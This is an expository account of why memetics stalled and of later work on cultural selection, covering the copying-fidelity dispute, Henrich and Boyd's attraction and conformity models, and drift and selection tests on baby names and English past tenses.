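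Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's 1976 model offers a simpler explanation. In it, a useful skill favours the genes that help people learn it, which can also produce better learners without any competition among memes for their own sake. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need evidence that brains grew in response to memes with no practical use. Chvaja complains that the memetic theory does not specify when memes should drive genetic change.

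He contrasts it with research on milk. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, in childhood, but some carry a gene that preserves it. If dairying gave carriers an advantage, the gene should be more common where people took up cattle farming earlier. Researchers compared many populations with different histories of farming and found that it is. Blackmore could not make such a comparison because all human populations have large brains.

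The account of religion as a virus of the mind has a similar gap, though part of the account is easier to test. In 1993 Dawkins suggested that some religious ideas spread because they include an instruction to spread them. A researcher can check whether a faith tells its members to seek converts before knowing how many members it has, and could then compare the growth of faiths with and without the instruction. Brodie's version is harder to check because he proposed that memes succeed by appealing to anger, fear, hunger or lust, and an inventive writer can find an appeal to at least one of these in almost any successful idea.

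### What memeticists found

A few memeticists did collect data or build working models. The journal's first volume included a paper by Michael Best on competition between populations of memes. Best wanted memetics to have operational definitions, which state what to measure, and he built software to track small evolutionary changes in culture, using text. In a summary for a *Memetics Symposium*, he also described simulations that compared genetic evolution, individual learning and social learning. Simulated creatures that learned from each other reached good solutions faster than those that learned alone, but when social learning competed directly with genetic evolution, genetic evolution won easily. A simulation proves little about human history, but this one did not support the idea that memes can easily steer genetic evolution.

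Gatherer produced a more developed study of the Eurovision Song Contest, in which countries enter songs and award points to each other's entries. The study began in the journal with *Birth of a Meme* (2004) and continued elsewhere. Certain pairs of countries regularly favour one another. *Comparison of Eurovision Song Contest Simulation with Actual Results Reveals Shifting Patterns* (Gatherer 2006) compared real results with simulated contests, which show how much mutual favour to expect without alliances. *Voting in Eurovision* (Gatherer 2007) considered three explanations for the pattern: political attitudes, regional tastes in music, and a memetic epidemic in which the habit of exchanging votes spreads. Gatherer concluded that the data supported an epidemic, which had by then nearly reached saturation. He also found that emigrant communities influenced the results.

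Gatherer's unit, an exchange of high votes between two countries, is easy to recognise, he had decades of complete records, and he named the rival explanations. But a rising curve that levels off is not enough to support his conclusion, because many processes produce one. Over the same period, many countries with similar tastes joined the contest, as did many with large numbers of emigrants elsewhere in Europe, and these entries could also have produced the curve. Showing that the habit spread by copying would require evidence that countries took it up after seeing others do it. The contest offers a possible measure of advantage in the extra points that a pair gains by exchanging votes. If the habit spread because it gained countries points, it should have spread fastest where the gains were largest and most visible.

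### Edmonds's three challenges

In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), Edmonds described himself as a memetic agnostic and warned that academics would look elsewhere unless memetics soon produced usable results. He quoted the philosopher David Hull's advice at the Cambridge conference: "Stop talking about Memetics and start doing it." Edmonds then set memeticists three tasks.

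He first asked for one conclusive case study, on a modest subject with good data. It had to identify a physical mechanism, outside the mind, that copies patterns many times with few errors. The chains of copying also had to be long. If thousands of people take an idea from one book and hardly anyone passes it on, the idea has spread but had no chance to evolve. Finally, the more successful memes had to have an advantage that a researcher could identify and compare, not just a plausible reason for their success.

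Edmonds suggested studying nursery rhymes. Children learn them by heart, rhyme and metre limit errors, and cheap printed books preserve versions from hundreds of years ago. Researchers could test how easily children remember rhymes that are new to them, then see whether the more memorable kinds lasted longer in print. His other example was legal phrases. Lawyers copy a phrase exactly once it has succeeded in court, because any change might invite a new interpretation. Court records show whether a phrase worked, and contracts show how often lawyers used it, so researchers could measure its advantage and its spread separately.

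He also required the numbers to agree with population genetics, including the Price equation. The Price equation holds for any data, so this requirement is weaker than it sounds. His demand for accurate copying is much stricter than Lewontin's conditions, so a study of a loosely copied custom could demonstrate cultural selection and still fail the test. That strictness is reasonable if the aim is to establish memetics in particular, but failure would not show that culture does not evolve.

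The second task was to develop a theory of when a memetic explanation is better than an ordinary one. Edmonds gave the example of learning that the number 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester. He might tell a friend, but people who need the bus will check the timetable rather than rely on a long chain of hearsay. The information spreads because it is true and useful to passengers. A nursery rhyme may spread because it is memorable, even if any other monotonous verse would send a child to sleep just as well. The theory would have to predict whether a case resembles the bus route or the rhyme, using information that researchers can obtain.

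By this standard, legal phrases could meet the first challenge without helping with the second. Lawyers copy a phrase because it wins cases, so their interests already explain its spread.

Edmonds imagined a theory that would compare what a meme contributes to its own spread with what it contributes to the people who have it. Religion shows why both matter. Suppose two faiths each grow from 1,000 members to 1,300 in a generation. Members of the first raise 1,300 children in the faith and make no converts, while members of the second raise only 800 but convert 500 outsiders. Membership totals would not distinguish the first faith, which could grow simply because its members have many children, from the second, which fits the image of a virus that spreads while reducing its carriers' reproduction. Most of the prominent memeticists thought religion harmed its carriers' reproduction, but J. D.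 Gottsch argued in the journal in 2001 that beliefs in gods had spread because they helped believers to reproduce.

Finally, Edmonds asked for a simulation in which memes emerge without the programmer building them in. The simulated individuals had to behave in ways that an outsider, such as a biologist, would find believable. Their interactions had to give rise to imitation, and that imitation to an evolutionary process that came to run largely on its own and no longer directly served the individuals. He compared the task to simulating the origin of life from chemistry. This standard is demanding, since evolutionary biologists could study finches without first explaining the origin of life.

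### The journal closes

The journal published its last issue in 2005. According to Chvaja, it closed for lack of good submissions, having published 41 original studies, about five a year, and four commemorative ones. Chvaja also reports, from a separate count, that only 41 articles indexed in Web of Science, a database of academic journals, used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004.

Edmonds wrote a closing article on "the revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy", which *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes at length. He distinguished a broad approach to memetics from a narrow one. The broad approach uses evolutionary models to study communication and other social behaviour without needing an analogy with genes, and people were continuing it under other names. He thought the narrow approach, which relies on a close analogy between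 memes and genes, had failed.

In his view, much of narrow memetics only described familiar things in new words. Calling a tune a replicator and its singers hosts does not give the tune any new properties. He also criticised the field's "extreme abstraction and over ambition". Memeticists had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had either evidence or detailed causal models. This criticism fits Blackmore's account of the brain, but not Best's software or Gatherer's voting records.

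Edmonds supported his verdict with a graph that appeared to show mentions of memetics peaking in 2001 and then falling steeply. Tim Tyler, a defender of memetics who has written a book on it, challenged this in a short video. The graph used Google Scholar, which takes a year or two to index new papers, so its counts for the most recent years were too low. In November 2008, Tyler repeated the search for papers containing "memetic", excluding "memetic algorithm", a problem-solving method in computing. He found mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006.

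Tyler's objection to the graph is sound, and Edmonds should not have inferred a decline from it. But the rising numbers do not show that memetics was producing results, because both critics and supporters use the word and the total number of papers in Google Scholar also grew over those years. The indexing delay also does not explain why the journal ran short of papers. The Web of Science count is separate evidence, although Chvaja credits it to the same article that, according to Tyler, had only the Google Scholar graph as evidence.

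### Why it failed

Chvaja judges a theory's success by how many scientists accept it and work with it, leaving aside whether it is true. He attributes the failure of memetics to two commitments. Memeticists shared Williams's and Dawkins's belief in replicators, so they spent their time looking for the meme. They also wanted memes to have interests of their own, which led them to separate a meme's success from the biological success of its carriers. This separation left them with few predictions, since a custom that spreads whether or not it helps people need not be more common in any particular environment.

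The gene-culture theorists expected culture to depend on circumstances. In 1995, for example, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated, from data on how often cultural groups in Papua New Guinea died out, that selection between such groups works over 500 to 1,000 years. Memeticists could have taken a similar approach, since they often wrote about "memeplexes", groups of memes that spread together. But Chvaja thinks Dawkins's hostility to group selection kept them from studying competition between groups of people.

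The first half of this explanation is convincing, but the second probably overemphasizes biological fitness. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did not ask in their survey whether churchgoers had more children, yet another team could still check their results forty years later. Edmonds's proposed nursery rhyme study would not have needed data on biological fitness either. Memeticists were entitled to separate a meme's success from its carriers' success, but they then needed another way to measure what made a meme successful, which they rarely provided.

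Popular publishing may have made this easier to neglect. Brodie and Lynch did not have to satisfy reviewers, and readers did not ask them for controls. Jesiek reports that Aunger thought the comparison with germs encouraged intellectual laziness, because an author could describe how an idea spreads without explaining how it changes. Later marketing books simplified the theory further. *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), by a critic of the field, compares memetics to the old theory of bodily humours, whose ready-made explanations got in the way of serious thought. But popular books cannot be the whole reason, because the journal was short of good papers even though it had peer review from the start.

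The simplest explanation for why memetics stalled is that its claims were false, but many of them were too imprecise for anyone to refute. Dan Sperber and Scott Atran did dispute the claim that people copy ideas accurately. Blackmore's claim that memes enlarged the brain has not been refuted, because she does not specify in her account what evidence would count against it.

Blackmore (2005), in a March lecture titled *Why is there still no science of memes?*, allowed that the idea might be wrong, untestable or circular. She also suggested that scientists might be doing memetics under other names, or that its implications might frighten people. She remained optimistic, pointing to growing research on imitation and to predictions that she said robotics, neuroscience and animal research had confirmed. But the growth of imitation research is weak support for memetics, because gene-culture theorists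 also expected imitation to matter. Her suggestion about other names is close to Edmonds's view of the broad approach, but it implies that the work did not need the concept of the meme.

Chvaja quotes two different replies from Dennett. In 1995 Dennett allowed that culture might be truly Darwinian and still resist scientific treatment, leaving people with only philosophical insight. On that view, the idea could be right even though the research failed, but memetics would not be a science. By 2017 he was defending the more definite position that words are literally memes that people can pronounce. Words are a much better unit than religions, since dictionaries list them and researchers can count their use. But Dennett also counted traditions such as rituals and recipes as memes, and using words as the unit does not settle what those traditions consist of.

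Tyler thinks memeticists caused some of their own trouble. In *Misunderstandings within Memetics*, he rejects the idea that memes exist only in brains, since computers can also copy ideas, and he rejects Blackmore's restriction of memes to imitation. In *Memetics Criticisms*, he answers the common objection that people design their ideas deliberately. Engineers designed both the VHS and Betamax video formats, but competition between the two still decided which became dominant. The example shows that design and selection can operate together, but an economist could describe the same contest in terms of prices and available films, without mentioning memes.

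Distin's 2011 book, *Cultural Evolution*, uses "meme" only in its references and in an appendix that explains why she abandoned the word. In 2019, after a meeting with other memeticists, Blackmore asked on her website whether memetics differed from conventional cultural evolution theory, and whether any testable prediction would distinguish them. If the two were the same, she wrote, she might as well give up on memetics. The spread of harmful customs, which she had presented as the special strength of memetics, cannot distinguish them, because Boyd and Richerson's models also allow it.

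## The dispute over copying fidelity, 1996 to 2008

Poor copying does not always prevent selection, because a large enough advantage can outweigh the losses. Suppose that people copy a rare variant 1 + s times as often as its rivals, and that each copy loses the variant's distinctive feature with probability u. The variant's share of the population then multiplies by about (1 + s)(1 − u) each generation, so it grows only if

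(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

If u is 0.2, one copy in five loses the feature, and the variant needs an advantage of more than 25% to spread. The chance that ten successive copies all preserve the feature is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

| Loss per copy | Advantage needed to spread | Ten-step chains still intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Just over 1 in a million | 99.999% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 60% |
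| 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.1% |

A variant can spread even when most chains of copying lose it. If 20% of copies lose the feature at each step and the variant has a 30% copying advantage, nearly nine chains in ten lose the feature within ten steps. The variant still grows by 4% a generation because the chains that keep it branch often enough to make up for the losses.

The loss rate also depends on the size of the unit. If a recipe has ten details and cooks forget each one 2% of the time, the complete recipe survives only 82% of copyings. To offset that loss, it needs an advantage of about 22%, while a single detail needs about 2%.

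The formula assumes that people acquire the feature only by copying someone who has it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought this was usually false of culture, and he built a rival theory on the idea that people also acquire features in other ways.

### Sperber's objection

In *Explaining Culture* (1996), Sperber wrote that a typical gene might mutate once in a million replications, so even a tiny advantage can have large effects over time. By contrast, Dawkins had admitted that every act of cultural copying may involve some mutation. If so, Sperber argued, the very possibility of cumulative selection is "open to question" (quoted in Gil-White, *Let the meme be (a meme)*, 2008).

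Sperber still had to explain why traditions last. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, illustrate his answer with Cinderella. Hardly anyone repeats the story word for word, but narrators keep returning to the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember. Sperber called such points of convergence attractors. Cultural attraction is the tendency of learners to reconstruct what they receive into similar forms, so that versions converge without accurate copying. For example, cooks like round numbers, so one who hears "9.7 grams of salt" and another who hears "10.4" will probably both remember 10, which keeps the recipe stable.

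*The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors* describes how Sperber demonstrated the idea with a grid of 100 squares, each standing for one possible version of a cultural item. Every item produces descendants and then dies. The descendants always land in a neighbouring square, so no copy is exact, but they are more likely to land on the side nearer an attractor. Items that start evenly spread over the grid end up clustered around a few squares.

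Sperber acknowledged that saying an attractor exists does not explain anything by itself. Researchers still have to look for whatever biases the changes, whether in people's minds or in their surroundings. In religion, for example, gods fit ordinary expectations about minds, since they get jealous and punish people, but they violate a few others by being immortal or reading thoughts. According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, laboratory experiments found that people remember and pass on such slightly strange ideas better than others. These experiments measure an idea's appeal separately from its spread, which Dawkins had not done.

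Sperber sharpened the objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, a chapter of *Darwinizing Culture* (2000). He set three conditions for replication, which Aunger's account shares: the source must help cause the copy, the two must be alike, and the likeness must come from information in the source.

Yawning meets only the first two conditions. One person's yawn sets off another's, and the yawns are alike, but the second person did not learn how to yawn from the first. Yawns can therefore spread through a lecture hall without any inheritance. Sperber argued that much of culture could be like this, so neither resemblance nor a known chain of contact is enough to show that memes exist.

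In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the same book, Aunger applied the three conditions to the candidate replicators. Photocopies and chain letters meet all three, because the machine takes the pattern from the original, but no memetic model that places replication in the brain does. Brains communicate by signals, so a listener has to turn speech back into thought and may supply much of the content.

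Sperber used language to show how much learners supply themselves. Children hear a word in very different contexts, sometimes used figuratively, and still arrive at much the same meaning as everyone else. He inferred that words mostly trigger knowledge children already have. He accepted that learning to tap dance involves more copying than learning to walk, but he thought memetics would be a reasonable research programme only if copying were the overwhelming influence on most of culture.

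Gil-White calls this test lopsided, because memetics passes only if copying is overwhelmingly dominant, while Sperber claims only that innate abilities "partly" shape what people learn. The strict standard seems fair for memetics, which its supporters presented as a general theory of culture, but it is too strict for a claim that selection shaped one tradition, such as tap dancing. Gil-White also doubts the language example. Innate knowledge may help every child learn a language, but it can't explain why the same ancestral language became Hindi in one place and Spanish in another.

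The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly argued in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) that accurate transmission is the exception in culture. Ideas change constantly as people communicate, but the results still fit the mind's modules, specialised mechanisms for subjects such as plants and animals. In his view, the ideas that fit these modules best are the easiest for children to learn and the most likely to recur in different cultures.

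Part of Atran's evidence came from how people restate proverbs, whose wording can be much more stable than their meaning. English speakers repeat "A rolling stone gathers no moss" exactly, but some take it as a warning against moving around and others as praise for it. A researcher would find nearly perfect fidelity when scoring the words but lower fidelity when scoring the interpretations. Gatherer raised the same problem with the example of the atheist who knows a creed by heart.

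### The drawing and the paper boat

Dawkins had already offered a defence in his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999). He imagined a line of children in which the first copies a picture of a Chinese junk, the second copies the first child's drawing, and so on. Errors build up until the picture is hard to recognise. In a second game, each child learns by demonstration to fold a paper junk and then teaches the next. Some chains fail because a child forgets a step, but in the others the last junk may be as good as the first.

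Dawkins argued that children can correct errors when they copy instructions. A child who sees someone fold a corner slightly off centre understands that it was meant to go to the centre and folds it there, so sloppy folding in one boat does not pass to the next. In the drawing game, a child cannot tell which wobbles in a line were intended, so errors can be passed on.

Sperber replied that this assumes what it should explain. The children see hands and paper, not an instruction, so each of them has to infer what the folder was trying to do, using what they already know about shapes and intentions. The neat fold would then come from the learner rather than the teacher, and would fail the third condition for replication.

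Each of them seems right about part of how the boat is copied. Children probably do not need a teacher to know that corners tend to go to centres, but they do need one to learn the order of folds that makes a junk rather than a hat. That order could therefore qualify as a replicator even if the precision of each fold does not. A transmission-chain experiment, in which each participant passes material to the next, could distinguish inheritance from reconstruction by teaching the first children an odd fold, such as one that deliberately stops a third of the way to the centre. If the odd fold survives down the chain, the children inherited it, whereas if it drifts back to the centre, they reconstructed it.

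Dawkins explained why it does not matter that no two of the paper boats are identical. According to Gil-White, he should have concluded that Darwinian evolution does not need replicators, but instead declared memes to be replicators after all. In 1976 "replicator" had meant something that almost always copies itself exactly. Gil-White complains that by 1999 Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore were applying the word to anything that evolves by selection, however inaccurate the copying. With that usage, evidence of low fidelity could never count against memes.

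One can defend Dawkins by saying that the meme is the instruction for folding the boat, not the boat itself. He suggested something similar in 1976, that the meme is whatever different versions of a theory have in common. The claim about instructions is easier to test, because an experimenter can write down the folds before the game starts and check afterwards which ones survived.

### Two attractors and a weak preference

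Sperber and Atran also concluded that low fidelity makes selection unimportant in culture. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted their premises for the sake of argument and used three mathematical models to show that this conclusion does not follow. They thought the criticism of assuming discrete, accurately copied units applied fairly to memeticists but not to gene-culture theorists. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, 19 dealt with continuous traits and allowed any amount of copying error.

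The first model concerns beliefs about the Moon, scored from 0 to 1. At 0, a person thinks that the Moon is a conscious being with goals and moods, and at 1 that it is just a big rock. Mixtures are possible, such as the belief that emotions account for 23% of the Moon's colour and the refraction of light for the other 77%. But people find such mixtures hard to think, so the two ends act as attractors. The model then works as follows:

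1. A learner picks someone to learn from. People with higher scores are slightly more likely to be picked, with a probability proportional to 1 + sx, where x is the score.
2. The learner misjudges that person's belief in a consistent direction. If the score is below a dividing point, m, the learner infers something closer to 0. If it is above m, the learner infers something closer to 1.
3. After a few rounds, almost everyone is near one end or the other. The population now has two discrete variants, although nobody copied accurately.
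4. The attractors then have little left to do, because people near 0 produce learners near 0 and people near 1 produce learners near 1. Only the slight preference for higher scores still changes the shares, and it eventually carries everyone to 1.

Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people with m at 0.6 and a selective advantage, s, of 0.05. Each act of learning halved the distance to the attractor, so five acts removed 97% of the distance. Selection is much slower. If 40% of people are near 1 after the first few rounds, a 5% advantage takes about 70 more rounds to raise that share to 95%. Attraction is the stronger force and determines what the variants are, but selection still determines which variant prevails.

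Henrich and Boyd also gave a real example, sharecropping contracts in Illinois. Most of these divide the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour, and contracts within a community hardly vary even though the quality of the land does. Simple ratios could be attractors because people remember them easily. The example makes the model plausible but doesn't test it, because they only supposed that farmers learn as the model describes.

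The argument does show that Sperber is inconsistent, because anyone who believes in two or more strong attractors for the same subject has little reason to reject models with discrete variants. But it does not apply where there is only one attractor. If everyone's memory of Cinderella drifts towards the same version, no variants remain for selection to act on.

Claidière and Sperber replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007) that Henrich and Boyd had misunderstood attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's first model, a learner always moves towards the attractor on the same side of the dividing point. Sperber had proposed only that a move towards an attractor is more likely than other moves, so a learner may sometimes end up at the other attractor. Claidière and Sperber modelled this probabilistic version and found that attraction and selection both affect the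 final outcome.

An example with two variants shows how much this matters. Suppose that A has a 5% copying advantage over B, but 10% of the people who copy A end up with B, while only 2% of those who copy B end up with A. A's share would settle at 17% under attraction alone, 100% under selection alone, and 23% under both. If both kinds of switch were a hundred times rarer, A's share would settle at about 98%, which is almost Henrich and Boyd's result. Their conclusion is therefore a good approximation only where people seldom switch variants, and researchers have to measure how often they do.

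### Majorities that correct errors

Henrich and Boyd's second model has two discrete variants, and each learner has a 20% chance of mistaking one for the other. If 80% of people have variant A and every learner copies one person, the next generation has 68% A and the one after that 61%. The population soon splits almost evenly, so traditions could not survive for long.

Errors become rarer if each learner observes ten people and adopts the variant that seems most common. When everyone has A, a learner adopts the wrong variant only after misjudging at least half of the ten. This happens about 2% of the time if chance decides ties, compared with a 20% chance of misjudging any one person. Even when learners misjudge 30% of the people they see, observing twenty people keeps the error rate to about 3%.

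This is a good answer to the claim that traditions cannot last because individuals copy poorly. But it does not show that useful new ideas will spread, because conformity works against anything rare. Henrich and Boyd therefore added a preference for copying successful people. In their example, people with A are twice as successful as people with B, learners copy people in proportion to their success, and A spreads readily despite the errors. A twofold advantage is large. Henrich and Boyd accept that weak selection can build adaptations over millions of years when genes are copied accurately, but would achieve little when copying is this inaccurate. They argue, however, that selection on culture is probably much stronger than selection on genes.

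The model also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Following the majority cancels out random errors, but if learners share a bias, as Sperber believed they do, it can make errors more likely. Suppose people misread A as B 60% of the time. A learner who observes one holder of A has a 60% chance of misreading it, but one who follows the apparent majority among ten has a 73% chance.

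### How much error selection tolerates

The third model deals with shared errors directly. It concerns a skill, such as making arrows, in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Copies are never exact and usually turn out worse. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, and copies scatter around that typical value by an amount β. The average skill then changes in each round by

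Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln N is its natural logarithm. The first term is what the typical copy loses. The second is how far the best of N copies can be expected to exceed the typical one. More learners mean more chances of a lucky mistake, and everyone copies the luckiest learner in the next round.

Skill increases if N, the number of learners, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical loss in copying and β is the scatter. A group needs 12 learners if the typical loss is three times the scatter, 84 if it is five times, and more than 600 if it is seven times. Random error therefore helps the group improve, while a consistent bias towards worse copies holds it back. Under the same model, a group can lose skills when it shrinks, and Henrich argued elsewhere that this happened in Tasmania over the last 8,000 years.

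The result requires that learners can recognise the best performer and that they all copy that person. The first condition is plausible for arrows, since hunters can see who brings home meat, but much less so for remedies, since patients often recover anyway. Henrich and Boyd themselves did not expect improvement in subjects such as some religious beliefs, where the bias is strong and learners vary little.

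Gil-White makes much the same argument without equations, using a tennis player called Bob whose serve everyone wants to copy. If watching Bob led people to do something random, his serve would not spread. If they copied it perfectly, it would spread to everybody but never improve. Cumulative improvement requires fidelity between these extremes. If every copy is slightly wrong but the errors scatter evenly around Bob's serve, the average serve is still Bob's, and when someone's error produces a better serve, people copy that one instead.

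The mutation rate in this example is 100%, which Sperber thought would prevent selection. Gil-White argues that the rate matters less than the size and direction of the errors. Even if players tend to err towards worse serves, the average serve can improve as long as some copies are better than the original. Improvement stops only when the bias is so strong that better serves practically never appear.

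He is also answering a definition that both sides had accepted. In 1966 Williams defined an evolutionary gene as hereditary information with a selection bias several or many times its rate of change. John Wilkins adapted the definition to memes, Hull welcomed it as a basis for memetics, and Sperber used it to argue that memetics was impossible. Williams's definition and the inequality at the start of this section are both limited because they treat a copy as either intact or lost. If every copy counts as lost, no advantage is large enough to meet either condition. But an inexact copy of a serve can still keep most of what made the original good.

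Gil-White argues that although Bob's own serve varies, learners can still copy it because they infer the serve he is aiming for. By 2000 Sperber accepted that people make such inferences, but he maintained that these mostly trigger knowledge learners already have. Gil-White answers that learners need to know what a serve is for, and nobody is born knowing the rules of tennis. Learners can therefore reconstruct a serve using other things they have learned from people. An attractor need not be innate, and one that a community has taught its members can differ from place to place.

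Gil-White's evidence that cumulative selection happens in practice is weaker. He cites technology and institutions, which have improved gradually even though people rarely copied them exactly before modern manufacturing. But engineers and lawmakers also improve things on purpose, which is guided variation rather than selection. To show selection, he would need records of competing designs and of who copied which.

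### What the dispute settled

By 2008 the two sides had moved closer together. In *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), Sperber and Claidière described much of the disagreement with Boyd and Richerson as only apparent, and acknowledged that Sperber had contributed to it by misinterpreting their views. They still considered the role of attraction a real disagreement.

Later work made that point harder to state precisely. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, treat selection as one of several forms that attraction can take. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction then means any change with a direction, including change by selection among accurate copies. They prefer a narrow sense, limited to cases where learners transform what they receive. The narrow sense is more useful because evidence can count against claims that use it. If every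 lasting tradition counts as attraction by definition, the concept has the same weakness as the meme does when memes are defined as replicators.

Sperber's objection succeeded against the claim that memes are replicators like genes. That claim requires copies to take their structure from the source, but learners often supply much of it themselves. No one in the dispute produced evidence that culture in general meets this requirement, and Gil-White, who defended Darwinian accounts of culture, agreed that memes typically do not replicate.

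The objection did not rule out cultural selection in general. Lewontin's conditions do not require exact copies, and Henrich and Boyd showed that even biased and noisy learning can preserve enough resemblance for selection to work. A model can show that selection is possible, but finding out whether it happened in a given case requires measuring how large the copying errors are, whether they tend in the same direction, and how strongly learners prefer one variant to another.

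The answers probably differ by subject. Acerbi and Mesoudi use baby names as their example of selection among preserved variants, because parents usually pick an existing name and keep it unchanged. They place Cinderella at the other extreme and most of culture somewhere in between. The balance can also shift with the level of detail. The plot of a story may pass from one teller to the next almost intact while the sentences change every time.

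## Measuring cultural selection, 2003 to 2025

Parents copy baby names accurately enough for selection to work on them, but that does not show that any name has an advantage. In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (2003), Hahn and Bentley argued that they could explain a century of American names without assuming that any name had an advantage.

### Names copied at random

They used a neutral model, a baseline in which people copy variants at random. If it reproduces the data, researchers have no need to assume selection. This one worked as follows:

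1. N babies start with N different names.
2. At each step N new babies arrive, and each takes the name of a randomly chosen baby from the step before.
3. With a small probability, μ, a baby gets a completely new name instead.

If parents copy names at random, a name that 2% of babies have is copied 2% of the time on average. No name has an advantage, but chance still changes the shares. Among N babies, a name with share p typically gains or loses about √(p(1 − p)/N) in one round of copying. For a name at 50%, that is 5 percentage points among 100 babies and half a point among 10,000. These changes accumulate, and a name that becomes common by luck is then copied more often because more people have it.

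Hahn and Bentley compared the model with the 1,000 most common names for each sex in every decade of the twentieth century, taken from a 5% sample of Social Security cards. Individual names entered and left the list. Mildred was ninth among girls in the 1900s but was off the list by the 1990s. Ashley, the top girls' name in the 1990s, was not on it before the 1950s. The overall pattern of popularity hardly changed, with a few names near 10% of babies and a great many near 0.01%. The average of 20 simulations matched this pattern almost perfectly (r² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Hahn and Bentley concluded that no preference, fitness or selection was needed to explain it.

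*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan) extended the result to archaeological pottery and technology patents. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn) found that random copying also fitted the popularity of American dog breeds over 50 years, apart from large swings in a few breeds. The random-copying baseline is useful because researchers can look for another cause where the data depart from it. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) used the baseline to compare whole fields, and found more sign of selection in the keywords of the physical sciences than in those of the social sciences.

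The match for names is less impressive than it looks. The best-fitting simulations had 4Nμ = 4, meaning that on average one baby per step received a new name, far too few for a country with about a million or more births of each sex every year. Drift is also weak in a population that large. A name given to 10,000 babies out of a million would typically gain or lose about 100 in a year by chance, too few to carry a name like Ashley from obscurity to first place in a few decades. Drift could be stronger if most parents copied names from a small circle of families, but Hahn and Bentley had no evidence that they did.

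Later researchers confirmed that the pattern was weak evidence of neutral copying. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that the statistics of names resemble pure drift even though the rise and fall of names is almost entirely deterministic. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of such tests, notes that other processes can produce the same distributions as neutral copying.

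The top 1,000 also left out the rare names, which are the most informative. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) used South Australian records that included names given only once. Even with the best-fitting innovation rate, the neutral model predicted too many names of middling popularity and too few very common ones. An aversion to new names could explain this mismatch, which a preference for them would have made worse, but O'Dwyer and Kandler did not fit that alternative rigorously.

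### Snuck and sneaked

A record of how one variant's share changed over time provides a stronger test for selection than a snapshot of all the variants. Under drift, the share should rise about as often as it falls, while selection should push it mostly one way. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, applied this test to English verbs that have two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck".

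Past tenses come close to having the alleles that Dawkins thought memes lacked, because a speaker who needs the past tense of "sneak" has to use either "sneaked" or "snuck". Comparing the shares of the two forms also removes a common source of error. Karjus points out in *Selection above the baseline* that a word can become more frequent simply because people discuss its topic more. If novelists write more about burglars, both forms will become more common, but the share of each need not change.

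Newberry and colleagues searched a corpus of more than 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. They kept every verb with two past-tense forms that each occurred at least 50 times, which gave them 36 verbs and 704,081 occurrences. For each verb, they grouped the years into periods and applied the frequency increment test, which geneticists had developed for DNA. It rescales each change in a variant's share:

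Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares at times t₁ and t₂. The division corrects for expected drift, since chance moves a share more over a longer interval and when the two forms are about equally common. Over ten years, a rise from 50% to 60% gives a Y of about 0.04, and a rise from 5% to 15% gives about 0.10, so the second change is more than twice as large relative to expected drift. If drift is the only cause, the values of Y should average zero, which a t-test can check.

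Newberry and colleagues rejected drift at the 5% level for six verbs. Speakers had moved towards the irregular forms "lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove", and towards the regular forms "weaved" and "smelled". Chance alone would produce about two such results among 36 verbs, so they reported a false-discovery rate of 30%. The test therefore gives good evidence that selection acted on some verbs, but weaker evidence about any particular one.

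The proposed explanation for the irregular forms is that speakers prefer past tenses that rhyme with other irregular verbs they hear. "Dove" gained on "dived" while "drove" was becoming more common with the spread of cars, and "quit" gained on "quitted" as "split" acquired the new meaning of leaving. In eleven verbs, the estimated selection favoured the irregular form when similar-sounding irregular verbs were becoming more common. This is still a correlation, but researchers can count the supposed cause, the use of rhyming verbs, without knowing how "dove" fared. They had no such independent measure of the psychological appeal that Dawkins attributed to the idea of God.

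Newberry and colleagues could not reject drift for most of the verbs, including "spilt" and "burnt". They also found stronger drift in rarer verbs, as the square-root formula predicts when there are fewer copies. Linguists had attributed the faster replacement of rare words to weaker selection against new forms, but stronger drift could also explain it.

The same test gave mixed results for the rise of "do" in sentences such as "You do not say". Newberry and colleagues rejected drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions, where "do" had become common first. They suggested that "do" rose in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency. The test cannot establish that the rise in questions was due to chance, because selection may have been present but too weak or too uneven to detect.

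### The effect of grouping the years

In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reran Newberry and colleagues' analysis with the original code and found that the results depended on how one groups the years. Newberry and colleagues had given each period a similar number of occurrences. For "light", this produced ten periods, the first covering 1810 to 1863 and the last 1994 to 2009. One could also use periods of equal length, or twice as many periods, and the data don't determine which grouping is right.

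Karjus and colleagues tried 13 groupings. In most of them, three to seven verbs showed selection, much as in the original study, though not always the same ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection in most groupings, and "sneak" did so in nearly all the groupings with periods of varying length but in none with periods of equal length.

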